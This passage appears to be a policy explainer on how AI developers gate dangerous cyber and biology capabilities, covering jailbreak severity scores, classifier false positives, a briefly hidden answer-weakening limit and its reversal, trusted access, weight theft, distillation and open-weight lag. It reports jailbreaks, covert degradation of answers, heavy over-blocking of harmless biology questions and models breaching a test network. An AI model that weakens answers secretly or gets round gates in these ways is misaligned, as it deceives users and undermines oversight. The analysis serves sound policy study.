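| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

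The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic can't lower the calculated level but can raise it, for example if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse in combination with another.

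Anthropic rated some invented and historical cases as examples. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it no longer does.

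Under these rules, the Amazon jailbreak would probably get CJS-0 too. It was easy to use and, after the press coverage, easy to find, but Anthropic's comparison put its capability gain at about zero. That rating depends on which flaws the researchers happened to test. If someone later used the same technique to find a flaw that no other model could find, the rating would jump. The government was worried about this possibility, which a scale based on what a jailbreak has already produced can't rule out.

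A developer that scores a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in concluding that other models can do the same thing. Outsiders can check that conclusion only if they have both the jailbreak and the output. Sharing findings with the government should help, because its testers can repeat the comparison.

Other scales put less emphasis on what attackers can get elsewhere. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes one from a bounty programme for AI models:

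Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

- BV is the share of the tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on.
- BM is the share of the tested models it works on.
- RT, from 0 to 1, measures how easily it can be used for different subjects.
- FD, from 0 to 1, measures how dangerous the output is.

A jailbreak that works on one company in five and two models in ten, with 0.5 for each of the other two measures, scores 3.8. If it worked on every company and every model, it would score 7. The score is useful for deciding which techniques the whole industry should fix first. But the formula has no separate term for what other tools can already do, so the Log4Shell jailbreak could get the same score today as in 2021.

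### Pressure to loosen

The government pushed Anthropic to tighten its limits, but the company's customers mostly wanted the opposite. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which affected people who wanted to understand a blood test or study for an exam. It said that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Since then, most of its changes have reduced the number of blocks:

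| Date | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 | More false positives in coding |
| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, with a better cybersecurity classifier and permission to look for flaws in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
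| November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

If we could multiply the last two cybersecurity figures, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as often as the older version of Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The true figure may be quite different, because Anthropic measured the two drops in different sets of products. Still, most of the cybersecurity blocks that users saw in the summer had probably disappeared by November.

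The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the August change as loosening the guardrails. The change mainly helped the public and health workers. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has since offered researchers the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users a less restricted model.

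Complaints can also lead to lost business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A customer whose work stops several times a day can switch to a rival with looser limits. If enough do, strict limits may reduce misuse of Fable without reducing misuse of AI overall, since some attackers will switch as well.

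Anthropic's rules let Fable find flaws that other widely available models can also find. We should therefore expect the restrictions to loosen somewhat as rival models improve, even if no customer complains.

Anthropic has also opened up Mythos itself. Any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. These businesses do not need to join a verification programme. Many more defenders can therefore use the model, but only for a task that Anthropic has chosen.

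OpenAI's customers have reason to make similar complaints, since OpenAI can apply rerouting and extra checks to a whole account. An honest security researcher may therefore lose more under OpenAI's approach than under Anthropic's, where a block affects one conversation. Someone who only occasionally asks about security may notice OpenAI's limits less.

### Better precision or a weaker limit?

A fall in the number of blocks can mean that the gate has become better at recognising harmless requests. It can also mean that the gate now misses more harmful ones. The number of blocks alone can't tell us which:

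B = cH + fN

- B is the number of requests the gate blocks.
- H is the number of harmful requests, and c is the share of them that the gate catches.
- N is the number of harmless requests, and f is the share of them that it blocks by mistake.

Because H is tiny compared with N, nearly all of B comes from the second part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate checks 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the company replaces it with one of two new versions:

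| Gate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Fall in total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95 | 50,000 | n/a |
| New version, more precise | 95 | 7,500 | 85% |
| New version, weaker | 60 | 7,500 | 85% |

The company could truthfully announce 85% fewer blocks in either case. The weaker gate misses 40 harmful requests instead of five, but users would notice no difference. The weaker gate would also look more accurate than the old version, because a larger share of its blocks would be correct.

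Three kinds of published figures would help separate the two cases. The most basic is the share of harmful requests that the old and new gates catch, measured on the same requests and reported with their false-positive rates. The results for Claude's self-assessment are in roughly this form, with 78% caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. The second is how well equally skilled attackers do against each gate in the same amount of time, because a gate may catch every plain request and still miss a disguised one. The third is how much of the fall in blocks comes from changes to the company's rules. If the company decides to allow a whole category of requests, blocks will fall even if the classifier hasn't improved.

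Anthropic published some of this for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity gate. The gate caught essentially all of the harmful examples in its test set, resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's gate had, and blocked far fewer purely defensive coding tasks. These results suggest that the gate became more precise. But when a gate already catches nearly everything in a test, the test can't show whether it has become slightly better or worse at harder cases.

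Part of the 60% fall also came from the decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much of the fall this explains. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, where the original code isn't available, because attackers do them more often than defenders. This distinction is sensible, but Anthropic has deliberately weakened the limit for source code.

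The evidence for the biology update is thinner. Anthropic wrote in August that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions, but gave no figure for how many it missed. In August, it also described the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described it as the fall in how often the gate stopped harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description is compatible with an unchanged limit on dangerous questions, while the August one leaves open whether some of the fallbacks that disappeared were ones Anthropic would have wanted to keep.

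## Can a limit work if users are not told about it?

When one of Fable's gates stops a request, the user normally sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic made one exception, for a limit on work that could help others build frontier AI models (the most advanced general-purpose ones). For about two days, its policy was to weaken answers to these requests without telling users. This is the best-documented case of a silent downgrade.

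### The limit on frontier AI development

Anthropic disclosed the limit on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card. It has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model" for these requests, and that the safeguards would instead "limit effectiveness". It named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations to push its answers in a certain direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which a company can attach for some requests and leave off for others.

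It is difficult to weaken a model without obviously breaking it. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Users would probably have noticed if the launch version had done the same.

The limit covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. The company said it set the limit because Fable might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract does little to stop people who are willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason, which was that Anthropic didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude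 for purposes such as optimising their own chips.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the affected share could be much higher. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The share would be lower if they sent more than average.

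### The reaction and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the limit "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies hype safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

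Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. As a result, he said, the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

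Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's or Neyshabur's objection, because Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

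Lambert had asked for almost exactly this solution. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible gates, and asked why it hadn't built one for AI research too. After the reversal, he praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust. Goldman reports that developers had already complained earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that made it worse.

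### What attackers learn from a notice

Anthropic apologised but defended its original reasoning. It argued that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

Suppose a user of the cooking assistant tries 20 wordings of a request for an apple cake recipe, and one of them gets past the limit. If the limit is visible, the user sees 19 refusals and one recipe, and knows within minutes which wording worked. If the limit is hidden, the user gets 20 recipes, 19 of which produce a flat cake. A user who can't spot the fault by reading the recipes has to bake them to find the good one, which could take 40 hours at two hours a cake.

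Secrecy therefore helps most when checking an answer takes a lot of time or computing. It does little against someone who asks for attack code and can run it straight away on a test machine. It helps more with AI development, where testing a change to the training process may take days of computing. However, the people Anthropic was most worried about work at rival laboratories, and they are better than almost anyone at spotting a poor answer.

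The argument about false positives is stronger, because a company that expects attackers to probe a limit will probably give it a wider safety margin, which affects more honest users. When Anthropic made the limit visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility therefore had a drawback for users too, though those affected at least knew which model had answered.

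A company could compromise by sending the notice a few days late. This would slow attackers who need to learn from one attempt before making the next. But an attacker could instead send all 20 wordings at once and wait. Honest users might also act on a weakened answer before the notice arrived.

### What honest users lose

Suppose a university team is training a model to read X-rays and asks Fable 5 to speed up its training code. The classifier misclassifies the request as frontier AI development, and the team gets code that works but is slow. The team assumes this is the best code Fable can write, concludes that the method is too expensive, and drops it. With a visible fallback, the team would know that Opus 4.8 had written the code, and could reword the request, try another company's model or hire a programmer.

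The team also can't report the mistake, because it doesn't know there was one. Understanding AI could publish its "What is protein?" example only because Fable's gate was visible. With a hidden limit, the company has to find nearly all the false positives itself. Outsiders would also have no easy way to check the company's estimate that the limit affects only 0.03% of traffic.

A hidden limit can make users distrust the model on far more requests than the limit affects. Suppose, using invented failure rates, that Fable normally fails at 20% of tasks and that the limit raises this to 40% for the 0.03% of requests it affects. Over 10,000 requests, Fable would fail about 2,000 times without the limit, and the limit would add fewer than one failure on average. But users who know the limit exists can't tell which failures it caused, so they may suspect it in any of the 2,000.

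A hidden limit would also distort research results. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 involve AI development, and Fable can do 80% of each type. If a hidden limit lowers its success rate on the AI development tasks to 60%, its total score falls from 80% to 74%. Readers would conclude that the model is less capable than it is. This could be dangerous if people use the benchmark as a warning of how much AI can speed up AI research, because the limit would lower the scores that should cause concern.

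### How long could a limit stay hidden?

Fable's limit was never completely hidden. Anthropic announced that it existed, and only concealed when it applied. Suppose instead that a company announces nothing, and that its limit lowers the model's success rate on certain tasks from 80% to 60%. A tester could look for the limit by comparing two groups of equally difficult tasks, one where it might apply and one where it can't. The second group could come from a partner with unrestricted access. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

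n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of tasks in each group.
- p₁ is the success rate without the limit, here 0.8.
- p₂ is the success rate with the limit, here 0.6.
- 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. If there is no hidden limit, the test will wrongly indicate one 5% of the time.
- 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If there is a hidden limit, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

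This gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4, or about 80 tasks in each group. The number depends heavily on how much the limit weakens the model:

| Success rate with the hidden limit (80% without it) | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 1,090 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 60% | About 80 |
| 40% | About 20 |

An organised tester, such as a rival laboratory or a benchmarking company, could run 160 tasks in a day. The model's developer could make the limit harder to detect by weakening the model less, but the limit would then protect less. At 75%, the people it is meant to stop would still succeed almost as often as before.

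A single user probably wouldn't notice even the drop to 60%. Someone who tries ten tasks should expect about six successes instead of eight, but an unrestricted model would get six or fewer 12% of the time by chance. Most users also have nothing to compare their results with.

Secrecy can still make jailbreaks harder to find after people know about the limit. An attacker who knows both success rates would need roughly 40 tasks to tell with the same confidence whether one wording avoids the limit. Testing 20 wordings would take about 800 tasks, compared with 20 requests if the limit were visible. An attacker willing to accept more mistakes could use fewer.

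Users may also discover a limit without using statistics. In February 2026, OpenAI was rerouting risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. It had published the rule but was still adding notices to its products. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user describes the model suddenly becoming slower and feeling different one afternoon. The user turned on the program's logs and found the name GPT-5.2 there.

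OpenAI gave notice late rather than keeping a policy secret, but the effect on trust was similar. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers" and suspected it of testing different models on customers without their knowledge.

A leak can also reveal a secret limit. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported. The blogger alex000kim (2026) read the code and found a setting that secretly added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions, to spoil the data of anyone who recorded Claude Code's traffic to train a competing model. Competitors now know about the fake tools and can try to filter them out.

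### Benchmarks had trouble even with visible fallbacks

Fable 5's visible gates also caused problems for independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how several of them handled refusals. They could count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer instead. In Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

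| Test | Share of tasks affected | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9, including answers from Opus 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | At least 38% | 93.2% with answers from Opus 4.8, 55.6% if refusals count as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Anthropic | 20.9% | 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 |

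The 38% for GPQA Diamond follows from the two scores, which differ by the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 ranked second or 94th, depending on how Vals AI counted the refusals. The counting method hardly affected its score on Vals AI's overall index (75.1% or 74.9%), because most tasks there didn't trigger the gates.

Both ways of counting are valid. The score with refusals or fallbacks included shows a biologist how useful the product is, but measuring what the underlying model can do requires a score from the unrestricted version, which outsiders couldn't get. Even Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, a test in which models rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the cybersecurity gate blocks that kind of work.

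The results also go out of date when Anthropic adjusts the gates, as it has done several times since. But because the fallbacks were visible, testers could separate the two models' answers and publish both scores. If Anthropic had silently weakened the same science answers, Vals AI would have had one score below the model's true ability and no way to tell how far below.

### Do developers still weaken answers without notice?

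Hidden weakening has interested developers most as a defence against distillation. A competitor who copies a model collects huge numbers of its answers and can't check them all carefully, so a small hidden flaw may do a lot of damage to the copy. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", the student being the model trained on the copied answers. Google didn't explain how they work. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) announced that the company was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

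It may be hard to hinder copiers without also making answers worse for customers. *The Distillation Game*, a paper that models the contest between a company and a copier who adapts, starts from the problem that the outputs most useful to customers can also be the easiest to imitate. A defence that withholds the most instructive parts of an answer may therefore also withhold them from a student who wants to learn. Fake tools are less of a problem because they are aimed at the copier's training data and needn't make the customer's answer worse.

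Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have notices for flagged requests. No public evidence shows that either company currently secretly weakens ordinary answers, but a well-designed secret limit would leave little evidence.

The law gives users only partial protection against hidden limits. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out facts that matter to customers. A company that sold full access to a model while secretly weakening it might break this rule. Anthropic could have replied that it disclosed the limit, and a court would have had to decide whether a paragraph in a 319-page document was enough. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. Neither law expressly requires a notice each time a company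 weakens an answer.

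## How can the capability spread without passing through the gate?

A gate, visible or hidden, affects only people who use the product it guards. Others can get the blocked abilities by using an approved customer's account, stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers, or waiting for another developer to release an equally good model. The last route requires no attack, and Anthropic can't prevent it.

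### Approved customers

Trusted access deliberately lets some people around the gate. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model. Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic chose the members itself. Twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, got the model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Companies controlled from China or Russia couldn't join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, roughly quadrupling the membership.

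Anthropic also announced a biology programme in June. It planned to give a small number of researchers from life science organisations access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry gates. The cybersecurity gate would stay on, so a dishonest biologist in the programme would gain no help with hacking.

OpenAI has admitted far more people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a pilot in February. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. By April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

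| Version | Intended users | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work under the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware and testing patches, but not stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised break-in tests, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

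OpenAI illustrated the difference between the versions with a publicly known flaw. The standard version refused to write code that exploits it. The version for verified defenders wrote the code and ran it on a test server, but wouldn't use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to use it on a live system too. The model can't tell from a web address whether the user has permission to attack the system there, so at this level OpenAI depends heavily on vetting users well and monitoring what they do. OpenAI warned that it may limit access for customers whose use it can't see, such as those whose contracts prevent it from storing their data. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have also had to use phishing-resistant logins.

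A group without approval gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel and got in through a contractor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg, one member worked for the contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group was still using the model about two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

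The group apparently did little harm, but it got in without defeating any classifier. More such cases are likely as these programmes grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved person has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one case in a year is then 71% with 50 organisations of 25 users each, and over 99% with 200 such organisations. The company can close an account once it notices the misuse, so the harm depends mostly on how soon it notices.

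### Stolen weights

After a thief copies a model's weights, the company can't shut off access to the stolen copy. The thief can run the model on private computers with no gate or monitoring, and can pass copies to others.

In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, but thought such states weren't prioritising this. Attackers' priorities can change faster than a company can rebuild its security. A state with no interest in biology might also steal the model for its hacking or programming skills, and would then have its biological capabilities too.

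One counter-measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which helps because the weights are so large. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them out would take about 18 days, giving security staff some time to notice. Such a limit does less against an employee with physical access to the machines.

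AI is also making this kind of break-in cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research, without deliberately adding a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

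This doesn't show that an AI model could steal Fable. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If this trend continues, serious attempts at theft may no longer require the resources of a state.

### Copies trained on the model's answers

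Outsiders can distill a model without breaking into the developer's systems, as long as they have enough accounts to collect its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google described an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts.

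Anthropic's figures average out to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. A company therefore has to find the accounts that belong together, as it does when an attacker splits a harmful task between identities. Fable's gates add some protection because they are also meant to catch requests that look like distillation.

It is less clear whether a copier can get the abilities that the gates block. If Fable refuses to write an exploit and Opus 4.8 answers instead, the copier can learn only from Opus 4.8's answer. A copy might then do well at ordinary tasks and badly at hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the part about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in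 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason.

However, a Chinese model can also lag on work that no cybersecurity gate has reason to block. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared an open-weight model with two of Anthropic's:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
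|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.9% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench, turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 was about as good as the others at science questions but far behind on both programming tests. Its score was about half of Mythos Preview's on PortBench and a little over a third on ExploitBench. Gates might explain some of the extra gap on ExploitBench, but most of it could be because GLM-5.2 was worse at long, difficult programming tasks.

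A copier may also get some hacking ability without seeing a blocked answer. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit flaws. The ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The companies that Anthropic accused in February were mainly after reasoning, programming and tool use, which Fable must offer to attract customers. A gate therefore probably slows the copying of hacking skills, but a model that copied the permitted skills well enough would also gain some hacking ability.

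### Rival models

Another company can also reach the same ability through its own research. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests with the safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, at 40.7%, but did about as well on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, with 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%. By then, anyone could use GPT-5.5, but only behind OpenAI's own gates.

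Open-weight models are a bigger problem because their developers can't impose a gate on people who run them privately, and users can remove the refusals trained into the weights. The time these models take to match the best closed ones therefore sets a rough limit on how long any gate can keep an ability scarce.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months across general abilities since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for cybersecurity, from October, that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

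| Source | Ability | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI got its figures by comparing GLM-5.2, released in June, with older American models. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December. In cybersecurity, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI did not measure a lag for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but this reflects its compliance with such requests rather than its capability in biology.

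The measured lag between open and closed models depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The larger gap may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro also vary by test. It matched a closed model released five months earlier on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed it about eight months behind across five fields.

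An attacker doesn't always need the best model. Lawfare argued that free open-weight models are already extremely useful for organising many kinds of cyberattack, even if they are worse at finding and exploiting flaws. These models are also cheap enough to run many times. In the joint British and American test that The Decoder reported, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and real ones might notice the failed attempts.

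Newer results suggest a smaller gap on some tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a WIRED story, describes a November test by the evaluation company Vals. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals in two simulated break-ins, compared with about 81% for an OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's. DeepSeek met 21 of the 31 goals in that scenario, and OpenAI's model met 27.

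Open-weight developers control the main counter-measure, which is testing a model before they publish it. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to strengthen the safeguards. Two weeks is short compared with the lag, and a developer can't recall the weights if it finds a problem after publishing them.

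### How long does a restriction need to last?

If hacking skills will spread anyway, restricting them in a model is useful mainly because it gives defenders a head start. AISI treats the period before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's ability on 7 April 2026. At the lower end of Epoch AI's cybersecurity estimate, an open-weight model would match it six months later, so attackers could download an equivalent on 7 October. Fable 5 went on sale with about the same ability on 9 June, two months into that lag, so its gate would have kept the ability from the public for only four months.

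Defenders can't use all of the six months to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. If we allow 59 days for both steps, the software's maintainers have to hear about a flaw by 9 August to be ready on 7 October. The table repeats the calculation for other lags:

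| Assumed lag | Open-weight equivalent arrives | Last day to report a flaw | Time to find it, launch partners | Time to find it, members from 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August | 9 June | 63 days | 7 days |
| 6 months | 7 October | 9 August | 124 days | 68 days |
| 7 months | 7 November | 9 September | 155 days | 99 days |
| 8 months | 7 December | 9 October | 185 days | 129 days |

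With a four-month lag, the organisations that joined in June would have had just a week. Adding members early can therefore help as much as keeping the gate in place longer.

The four-month row was too pessimistic for this model. At the end of July, the best open-weight models still scored far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. AISI had warned that its measured lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Logan Graham was similarly unsure in April. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* quotes him on the need to prepare for such abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months", or between October 2026 and April 2028.

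Closed models keep improving too. By December, OpenAI's newest models could break into a network that its earlier model could not, so defenders who were ready for Mythos Preview may already need to prepare for a more capable model.

### What defenders did with the time

The large companies in Glasswing used their head start well. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

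Mosk compared 13 large American firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. Relative to the firms without access, those with it more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Some of this increase may reflect other differences between American and Chinese firms. According to a post quoted by Mediafax, the increase is only about 40% when compared with large firms outside China.

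Firms outside the programme may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview and had to compete with it. After the launch, those who had worked only on the members' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

Mosk also found that the share of members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share fell because members disclosed more flaws. For example, if a company used to disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploited 14, the share was 1.4%. If it now discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share is about 0.6%. This is still good news for defenders, because publishing so many more flaws could have led attackers to exploit more of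 them, but apparently didn't.

Patching has been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Businesses fixing their own code with Claude Security, a tool that then ran on the weaker Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The volunteer projects lacked people to check and repair code, and a model that is better at finding flaws can make that shortage worse.

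Later figures look worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, but its public ledger listed only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Most findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 valid ones that had, which is a fairer measure. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, and at that pace the remaining reports would take more than 50 years to clear.

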